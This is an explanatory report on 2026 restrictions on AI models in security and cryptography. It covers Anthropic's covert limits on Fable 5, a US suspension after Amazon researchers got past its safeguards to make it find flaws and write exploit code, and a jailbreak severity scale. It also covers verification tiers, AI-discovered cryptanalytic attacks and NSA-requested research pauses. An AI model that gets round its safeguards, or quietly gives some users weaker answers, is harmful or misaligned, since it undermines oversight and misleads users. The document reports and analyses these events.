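Critics soon accused Anthropic of quietly giving some Fable 5 users weaker answers. The accusation was accurate but concerned only the development of the most advanced AI models. The blocks on hacking and biology were visible from the start.

Claude Fable 5's 319-page system card originally described limits on the model's effectiveness when users asked for help with, for example, the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic has since replaced that wording, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

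Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 would speed up developers whose models were just as dangerous but less well protected. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for such research while hindering everyone else. His objection is strong because the restriction served Anthropic's commercial interests as well as its safety argument, and outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

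On 10 June Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. It said it had hidden the limit to release the model quickly, because visible safeguards take longer to build when users can probe them for weaknesses (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the subject restricted, and the revised system card lists it alongside cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

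### Nineteen days offline

The White House published an executive order on 2 June that invited developers to voluntarily show certain powerful models to the government before anyone else. A classified threshold determined which models the order covered.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

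According to RUSI, the order cited concerns over "emerging and foundational technologies", a category Congress created in 2018. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. It covered people who used a model on its maker's servers, whereas earlier rules on model weights covered copies of a model.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. According to *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What*, officials believed that such a bypass could give the public the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic considered those abilities safe for only a few users.

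Anthropic disputed this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence that the bypass had given access to anything more dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the same standard would halt nearly all releases of advanced models, because nobody knows how to make safeguards that cannot be bypassed.

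A large group of security leaders also objected in an open letter that Sunday. Bruce Schneier expected other companies' models to match Mythos within months, and open-source models slightly later. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, thought officials should ask whether a restriction reduces risk or "mainly slows down the people trying to make systems safer". A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to fix flaws, which was the purpose of Glasswing. But this order took the models away from defenders too.

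The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce officials dropped their licence requirement after Anthropic promised to give them earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses promptly, and provide computing power for government testing, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

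Anthropic also trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong.

Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). No statute required this approval before release, but Commerce officials had begun to treat the most advanced models much like high-end chips or cryptographic systems, according to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI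 was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### A severity scale for bypasses

Part of the dispute was about how much a bypass matters, and the industry had no agreed way to measure this. In July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below.

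1. Reviewers judge how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. If the answer is no further, the rating is CJS-0 and they stop.
2. Otherwise they also score how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it.
3. They add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise this level, for example if the bypass has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

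Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then, a bypass that got a model to find the flaw would have rated as serious. The same bypass would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic says the Amazon finding gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so it would presumably rate CJS-0 too. Ratings will tend to fall as freely available models improve, even if safeguards do not.

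The same document sorts security work into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and should also block high-risk work, including penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. They often allow low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, as well as research tests of the cryptographic protocols that protect web traffic. They should allow benign work, such as debugging.

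Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It planned to keep blocking high-risk work until it had better ways to identify legitimate users.

### The three tiers of October 2026

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three and moved Glasswing members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

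| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
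| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for Defense Access must prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have basic protections such as multi-factor login. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. A company's own testing team must document its security programme, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show experience, through professional certificates, published work or a redacted report. An established testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a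 year and have two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent client work.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank payment networks, and must list the tasks that Red Team Access does not allow. Anthropic reviews each application "in collaboration with the US government". It does not say which agency takes part or whether officials can veto an applicant.

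All three tiers ban extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data. The tiers relax only the hacking safeguards, so the biology blocks remain. The cryptanalysis block of December 2026 overrides all three tiers.

Suppose an electricity company has three jobs to do. The first is to patch known flaws in its office software. Its programmers can use the ordinary public models for this. If a classifier blocks them by mistake, the company can apply for Defense Access, although approved users still run into some mistaken blocks.

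The second job is an authorised penetration test of the office network. If the company has its own testers, it applies for Red Team Access. If it hires a firm, the firm applies instead and then needs separate approval to use Claude for clients. Under the usual form of approval, the firm's staff operate the model, and the electricity company sees only finished work that those staff have reviewed. If Anthropic met its targets, the two approvals would take about three weeks.

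The third job is to test the systems that control the grid. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. The company would have to show that the test required more than Red Team Access permits, then wait for a joint review with no target date. The test could not cause physical damage. If a European or Brazilian operator applied, officials of a foreign government would help judge whether it could use the model on its own grid.

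### Defenders, large organisations and the attacks of autumn 2026

Security workers had complained about mistaken blocks since Fable 5 appeared. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" at launch. RUSI reported another complaint: some researchers did not understand what kind of access companies had given them. It asked who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what an excluded applicant can do. Anthropic's October rules answer much of the question about criteria. But the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant's main remedy is to reapply after seven days.

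The rules favour large organisations. An independent researcher cannot go beyond Defense Access, however strong their record, so they cannot use the programme for penetration tests or exploit development. Small firms must assemble more documents than firms with a recognised credential. Glasswing's first partners also received free credits and a six-month head start on tools that other defenders could not yet use. There is a reasonable case for part of this advantage, since a flaw in Windows or Chrome affects far more people than one in a small company's product. The user limits also make it harder to share or resell powerful accounts. Administrators count towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in every workspace until it complies.

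Meanwhile, AI-assisted attacks increased. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a rate of about 1,600 a month, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

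These reports show that attackers can turn to open models, which the restrictions do not cover. They do not show how much of the increase AI caused. Investigators only suspect that many of the Japanese breaches involved AI, and heightened concern may have led more victims to report. The reports also do not show that the restrictions failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Mythos had been public.

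The British agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. For most victims, access to Mythos probably mattered less than installing updates promptly and securing their accounts. Anthropic requires no verification for that work, but the classifier it added in June to satisfy the government made mistaken blocks more common in routine coding and debugging, which include some work on fixing flaws.

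## What AI systems found in cryptography in 2026

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found mistakes in how programmers had implemented sound cryptographic methods. By July Anthropic was using the same model to find weaknesses in the methods themselves. A software update can repair a mistake in one program, but a weakness in a method affects every program that uses it, and replacing the method can take years.

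### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. Its designers include researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). In May it entered the third round of NIST's search for additional signature standards as the only lattice method among nine candidates, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, but nobody had deployed it.

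A HAWK public key describes a lattice of dots in a way that hides its orientation, and anyone who works out the orientation can forge signatures. Some lattices have symmetries, such as a square grid, which looks the same after a quarter turn. Researchers had already proved that an unusual symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack, but they did not know whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one.

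The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. The designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for cryptanalysts. The expected work to break it fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions proposed for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition in July, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

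The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and verify the attack. The Anthropic researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised it on matters such as keeping track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work.

Anyone can check this result by running the published code against HAWK-256 and seeing whether it recovers the key in a few hours. Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), found it worrying that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than the experts who had reviewed HAWK for two years.

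### Reduced-round AES

Reduced-round AES leaves out some of the cipher's scrambling rounds. With a 128-bit key the full cipher has ten, and each extra round makes the key much harder to recover. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known attacks at about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. The cipher's safety margin is the gap between the most rounds anyone can attack and the full ten.

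Mythos Preview improved a type of seven-round attack that computes a huge table in advance and then looks up partial results in it. At one stage, the earlier attack had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but combined with some other savings, it made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

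The attack is still far from practical. The attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages under the same key, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second. Green called the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and questioned how much of the speed-up was real, since nobody can run the attack to measure it.

The model did almost all the mathematical work, but a researcher had to prompt it to keep trying. Its first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied to yield anything. The researcher replied that models tended to think the problem was impossible and so did not try. Over the next three days the researcher sent only three more substantive prompts. None were technical, and one was an instruction not to switch to an easier cipher. The main idea appeared three days later. The model took about a week to produce the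 result, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

Anthropic also described early results on other ciphers.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, for low-power devices | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Fewer than 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer |
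| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

The LEA attack is a much larger advance than the AES one, and it is easier to trust because it runs from start to finish. It still leaves 11 rounds of LEA unbroken.

### CryptanalysisBench

Single successes do not show how often a model fails, so Anthropic worked with academics in Switzerland, Israel and Germany on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks drawn mostly from methods submitted to NIST competitions. Researchers already knew of practical attacks on 49 of the methods. Nearly all the other 142 had no known practical attack, so the team also made weakened versions with shorter keys or fewer rounds.

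In each task, the model receives a method's source code, while a separate machine holds the secret key and answers only permitted queries. The model must write a program that wins a defined game, such as recovering the key or forging a message. The system then runs the program again with fresh secrets. In games where a guess has an even chance of success, the program must win at least 17 times out of 20, which random guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts.

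Each model had two attempts at a task and needed to succeed in one.

| Model | Known practical attack | Weakened, easy | Weakened, medium | Weakened, hard | No known practical attack, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
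| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

The last column makes the models look better at cryptanalysis than they were. Together they broke 14 methods at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited errors in the designers' sample code and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only two, neither against a NIST standard, exposed a flaw in the design itself. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found that SpoC, a candidate for small devices, mishandles empty messages in a way that reveals the key. Mythos 5 also broke KINDI, an early post-quantum candidate. Its designers had left out a standard protection because they thought they had proved it unnecessary, but the proof contained a false step.

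The scores in the first column may partly reflect memory, since a model can learn a published attack in training. Fluri and colleagues tested this with AIMer, a Korean signature method, because the attack on its core appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. The attack works when someone reuses one secret with many different public values. Two of the six models tested recovered the secret from only 25 such values, and none managed it with 15. The successful models devised their own attacks, though none rediscovered the published paper's main method.

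In most failures, the models identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working program. None reproduced the 2022 attack on SIKE, for example. These failures suggest that better programming or larger budgets would raise the scores even if the models understood cryptography no better.

Even GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, broke 32 of the 49 methods with known attacks. The team could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the work, and it could test Mythos 5 only with help from colleagues at Anthropic. So by July, safeguards against hacking were interfering with academic research on cryptanalysis, months before any company announced a policy on it.

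### The RSA records of September

Before September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored had 829 bits, a record set in 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how two larger ones were factored that month. On 3 September, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of Devin, the company's coding agent. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number.

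Factoring records are the easiest of these results to check, because anyone can multiply the two primes and compare the product with the original number. The agents contributed programming, adapting existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, which AI companies own in large numbers. They then ran it on machines that would otherwise have been idle.

The software uses the number field sieve, the best published method for factoring large numbers since the 1990s. The method collects a huge number of numerical relationships and combines them with linear algebra to find the factors. The standard formula for its running time gives a rough estimate of how much computation the new records required.

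| Length of the number | Work compared with the 2020 record |
|---|---|
| 829 bits | 1 |
| 862 bits | about 2.6 times |
| 896 bits | about 7 times |
| 1,024 bits | about 200 times |
| 2,048 bits | more than 200 billion times |

An organisation with thousands of fast chips can do seven times as much work without any new mathematics. Lu and Weis did more work under the existing formula, which a better factoring method would have changed.

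Engineering of this kind can still break real systems. Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of graphics processors could now attack 1,024-bit keys. Public web certificates stopped using keys that short more than a decade ago, but some older devices and email systems still use them. Breaking the usual 2,048-bit keys takes about a billion times as much work as breaking 1,024-bit ones, so faster software alone will not threaten them.

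### Anthropic's lattice papers

Lattices underlie most of the new post-quantum standards, so a weakness in them would affect the methods meant to replace RSA. On 16 November Anthropic shared lattice results with several outside cryptographers. Two weeks later some of those cryptographers published the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) statement *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

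The standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make keys shorter and calculations faster. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks before Anthropic's work made essentially no use of these patterns. Anthropic's main result is an algorithm that exploits them, but it would need a large quantum computer, which nobody has built.

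The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the number of steps grows as the problem becomes extremely large. For a lattice built from pieces of size *n*, that number grows roughly as *n* raised to the power *c* × log *n*, where *c* depends on the number of pieces and on details of the algorithm. For large *n*, this quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers want an attacker to face.

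Both main lattice standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use pieces of size 256. The logarithm of 256 to base 2 is 8, so if *c* were 1, the attack would take 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which is alarmingly few. If *c* were 16, it would take 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimated that breaking the smallest versions of the standards with this attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less work, though they are still far beyond anyone's reach. The stronger versions of the standards use more pieces of the same size, so the attack's slow growth in *n* does not directly help an attacker against them.

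These numbers matter because Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM to protect real traffic. Ryan advised ML-KEM's users to do nothing for now, because a rushed replacement would be more likely to introduce a mistake than to prevent an attack. CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, with the highest security level each application can support. But it thought researchers would probably improve the attack soon, and it could not say whether the improved attack would work on the sizes in use.

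Some of the papers' results were also reassuring. Anthropic found no better attack that runs on ordinary computers against any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Some of its theorems strengthened the case for those unstructured lattices, which slower alternatives are based on. A failed search is only modest evidence of safety, but it is stronger evidence when the searcher has just succeeded against a closely related target.

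The four papers come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), which credits AI with the discoveries, cautions that the theorem in the Lean file may differ from the claim in the paper. People still have to compare the two. Lean also cannot show whether an attack is affordable, so CIRG had to estimate the cost separately, with some help from AI models.

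### What the autumn's proofs mean for codes

AI systems also proved several famous mathematical statements that autumn. Most of these theorems have little direct effect on encryption, although some people assumed that the proofs put it at risk.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, so they differ only in a sign. For a 100 by 100 grid, the determinant takes fewer than a million operations, while the best-known method for the permanent takes about 10³². The theorem establishes that no sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent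 efficiently as the grid grows.

This does not prove that any code is safe, because a codebreaker's program can also compare numbers, examine individual bits and choose between courses of action, which the theorem does not cover. A proof of the better-known P ≠ NP would cover such programs, but it would show only that certain problems are hard in the worst case, whereas a code must be hard to break for nearly every randomly chosen key. Factoring is also probably not among the hardest problems that P ≠ NP concerns, so it could be easy even if P ≠ NP is true.

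A result from October sounded more alarming. OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Cryptographers have since used the algorithm from the disproof to devise slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. It therefore saves no time on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory.

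Faster matrix multiplication could in principle help with attacks that rely on linear algebra. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a method that multiplies two *n*-by-*n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, and proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent. The previous best was about *n*^2.37. For matrices with a million rows, the new method takes about a fifth as many steps, which is equivalent to a little over two bits of key length, but its overheads could easily cancel that gain. The number field sieve would gain even less, because its matrices consist almost entirely of zeros and specialised methods already take advantage of that. The proof that 9/4 is the limit slightly favours defenders, since cautious designers had often assumed that attackers might one day reach an exponent of 2.

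The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November, describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof does not by itself break RSA, as people had long speculated it would, because knowing how many primes to expect in a given range does not reveal which two someone multiplied to make a key. Mathematicians had also believed the hypothesis for more than a century. A codebreaker could have used any fast factoring method that depended on it without waiting for a proof, because multiplying the factors would have shown whether the method worked. New ideas in the proof could still help someone find such a method, but nobody has published one.

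These proofs matter more as evidence of what the models can do. In July, Anthropic had already linked its cryptographic results to AI's recent successes in pure mathematics and warned that the same abilities might soon have practical consequences.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

It also asked in July how researchers should respond if a model broke a code that people actually used. Within months this was no longer hypothetical. The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 5 December disclosed a few facts about what they had found:

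- Researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models.
- The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed and no software update can remove them from the affected methods.
- They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they have nothing to do with the lattice papers.
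- The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries or any estimate of what an attack would cost. Three days earlier, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the US government had acknowledged discoveries affecting some deployed cryptography but would not say which methods were weak.

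The companies and the government urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. This suggests that the problem is not in a secret-key cipher such as AES, because the move would not help there. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, so they seem to take the danger seriously but not to expect attacks within weeks.

Outsiders tried to work out the rest. *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's guidance as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves might be broken. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, warned about "anything that uses RSA".

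On 7 December the New York Times reported that the weakness involves elliptic curves. *NSA teme que IA coloque em risco um dos pilares da segurança* (Volz and Savage, 2026), a Portuguese version of the story, describes concern within the Trump administration about a common internet encryption standard. According to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the newspaper's sources said that Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated it in November. Neither company has confirmed this.

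"Replicated" may not mean the same thing as "separately", the word the companies used. If OpenAI's researchers found the weakness without any hint, other laboratories with similar models could probably find it too. But if the researchers already knew that elliptic curves were vulnerable, their search was much easier, and their success is weaker evidence of how soon someone without that knowledge would find the weakness.

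The Times could not determine how severe the weakness is. *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) reports that one of the newspaper's sources said only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography appeared to be exposed. That could mean curves with short keys or some special structure. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that certain special curves are easy to break, and standards exclude them. The Ethereum Foundation has called the curve BN254 insecure. But nobody has said publicly which curves the companies' discovery affects, and no company or agency has said that the curve protecting Bitcoin is one of them.

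Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it, or an RSA factorization by multiplying the factors, but the public has no code, paper or computer-checked proof with which to test the December claims. The best evidence for them is that two competitors reported weaknesses and the US government acted on the reports. The weaknesses are therefore probably real, but a bank or a software company can't judge from this evidence how soon an attacker could use them.

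## How AI cryptography work came to be restricted, October to December 2026

Officials and companies have said almost as little about the restrictions on this research as about the weaknesses. Much of what the public knows comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts partly conflict.

### Private talks and reported pauses

The government and the AI companies began discussing the problem in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report of 6 December that names no sources. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies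 to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

Reuters gave dates for two of the pauses the same day, citing two anonymous sources in a report carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Both said Google had effectively halted its cryptography research in November and that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request.

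Reuters did not say in which month OpenAI paused. The Information was the first to report the pause, on 30 November, in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told the company's researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused because the NSA asked them to.

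These accounts differ on how much work stopped. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times reported on 4 December that the NSA wanted the companies to confine further work to small teams that cooperated with the agency, so some research may have continued. Anthropic shared its lattice results with outside cryptographers in mid-November and published them on 30 November, so if it had paused by then, it could still publish at least some of its results.

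The dates fit the New York Times' later report on the elliptic-curve weakness. Anthropic had reportedly known about the weakness since at least October, when its pause began. If OpenAI replicated the finding in November, it was probably still doing such research that month. Similar reports from several news organisations are better evidence than one report, but they may share some sources.

One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. But the estimates are of models' general ability, and a Chinese company could be much further behind in cryptanalysis, or could have started earlier.

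VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei likened this to "a secret regulatory regime". If this is accurate, the cryptography pauses were part of a wider practice of private supervision that went beyond the voluntary previews the White House had announced in June.

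### The public warning of 2 December

The government made its concerns public on 2 December, when the NSA told those who own, operate or supply national security systems, such as classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The government did not announce any limit on research. The NSA's press release, reproduced in Design & Reuse's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, attributed part of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. The agency was especially concerned about hardware whose built-in cryptography is difficult to update, because a device bought now might stay vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

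The accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved for these systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that some of these methods are commonly used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might serve as a stopgap where operators could not yet upgrade.

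Part of this was already scheduled. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An executive order in June had also set deadlines of 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures in the most important government systems. Officials now cited discoveries by AI companies in addition to the prospect of quantum computers.

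The same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director published a joint statement. They acknowledged discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat." They also wrote that the newest American models had solved some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and that their mathematical abilities had "real implications" for the systems that secure communications.

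Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed a faster migration that day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". VandeHei reported that the agency had issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected.

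NIST, which sets the civilian standards, followed on 3 December. Soghoian reports that the agency remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ones, but did not name any affected method. As Soghoian understood it, experts outside the companies who knew the details had agreed to keep them secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

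### The companies' statement of 5 December

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also announced that they were adding safeguards to stop both the models they sell and those they use themselves from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption.

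Part of the companies' statement reads like an argument against a long pause, though they did not mention a pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, saying that it shows what the models can do and gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

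The White House promoted the statement on X, along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who praised the companies' cooperation with the government. The companies and the administration therefore publicly agreed on migration and on keeping the attack methods secret. They may have disagreed about how much research should continue, and Reuters saw hints of this tension in the statement.

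### The NSA's proposals and its denial

The Reuters report described three rules that the NSA was considering and had already shared with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit commercial customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.

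Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department has traditionally handled controls on American technology. Clearances are common for private employees on government projects, but the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Reuters judged that a clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s.

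The rule could also exclude many of the people who now do the work. American AI companies employ foreign experts and would have to seek exemptions or confine important research to American staff. One source told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and deny them access to it.

Giving the NSA a first look at results would resemble the review scheme of the 1980s, in which cryptographers sent manuscripts to the agency before publication but could still publish whatever they liked. Reuters did not report whether companies would keep that freedom under the new proposal. If they did not, the NSA could suppress results as well as read them early, which would be a much greater power.

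Industry and independent experts opposed the proposals almost immediately, arguing that limits on research would harm national security (Geller 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

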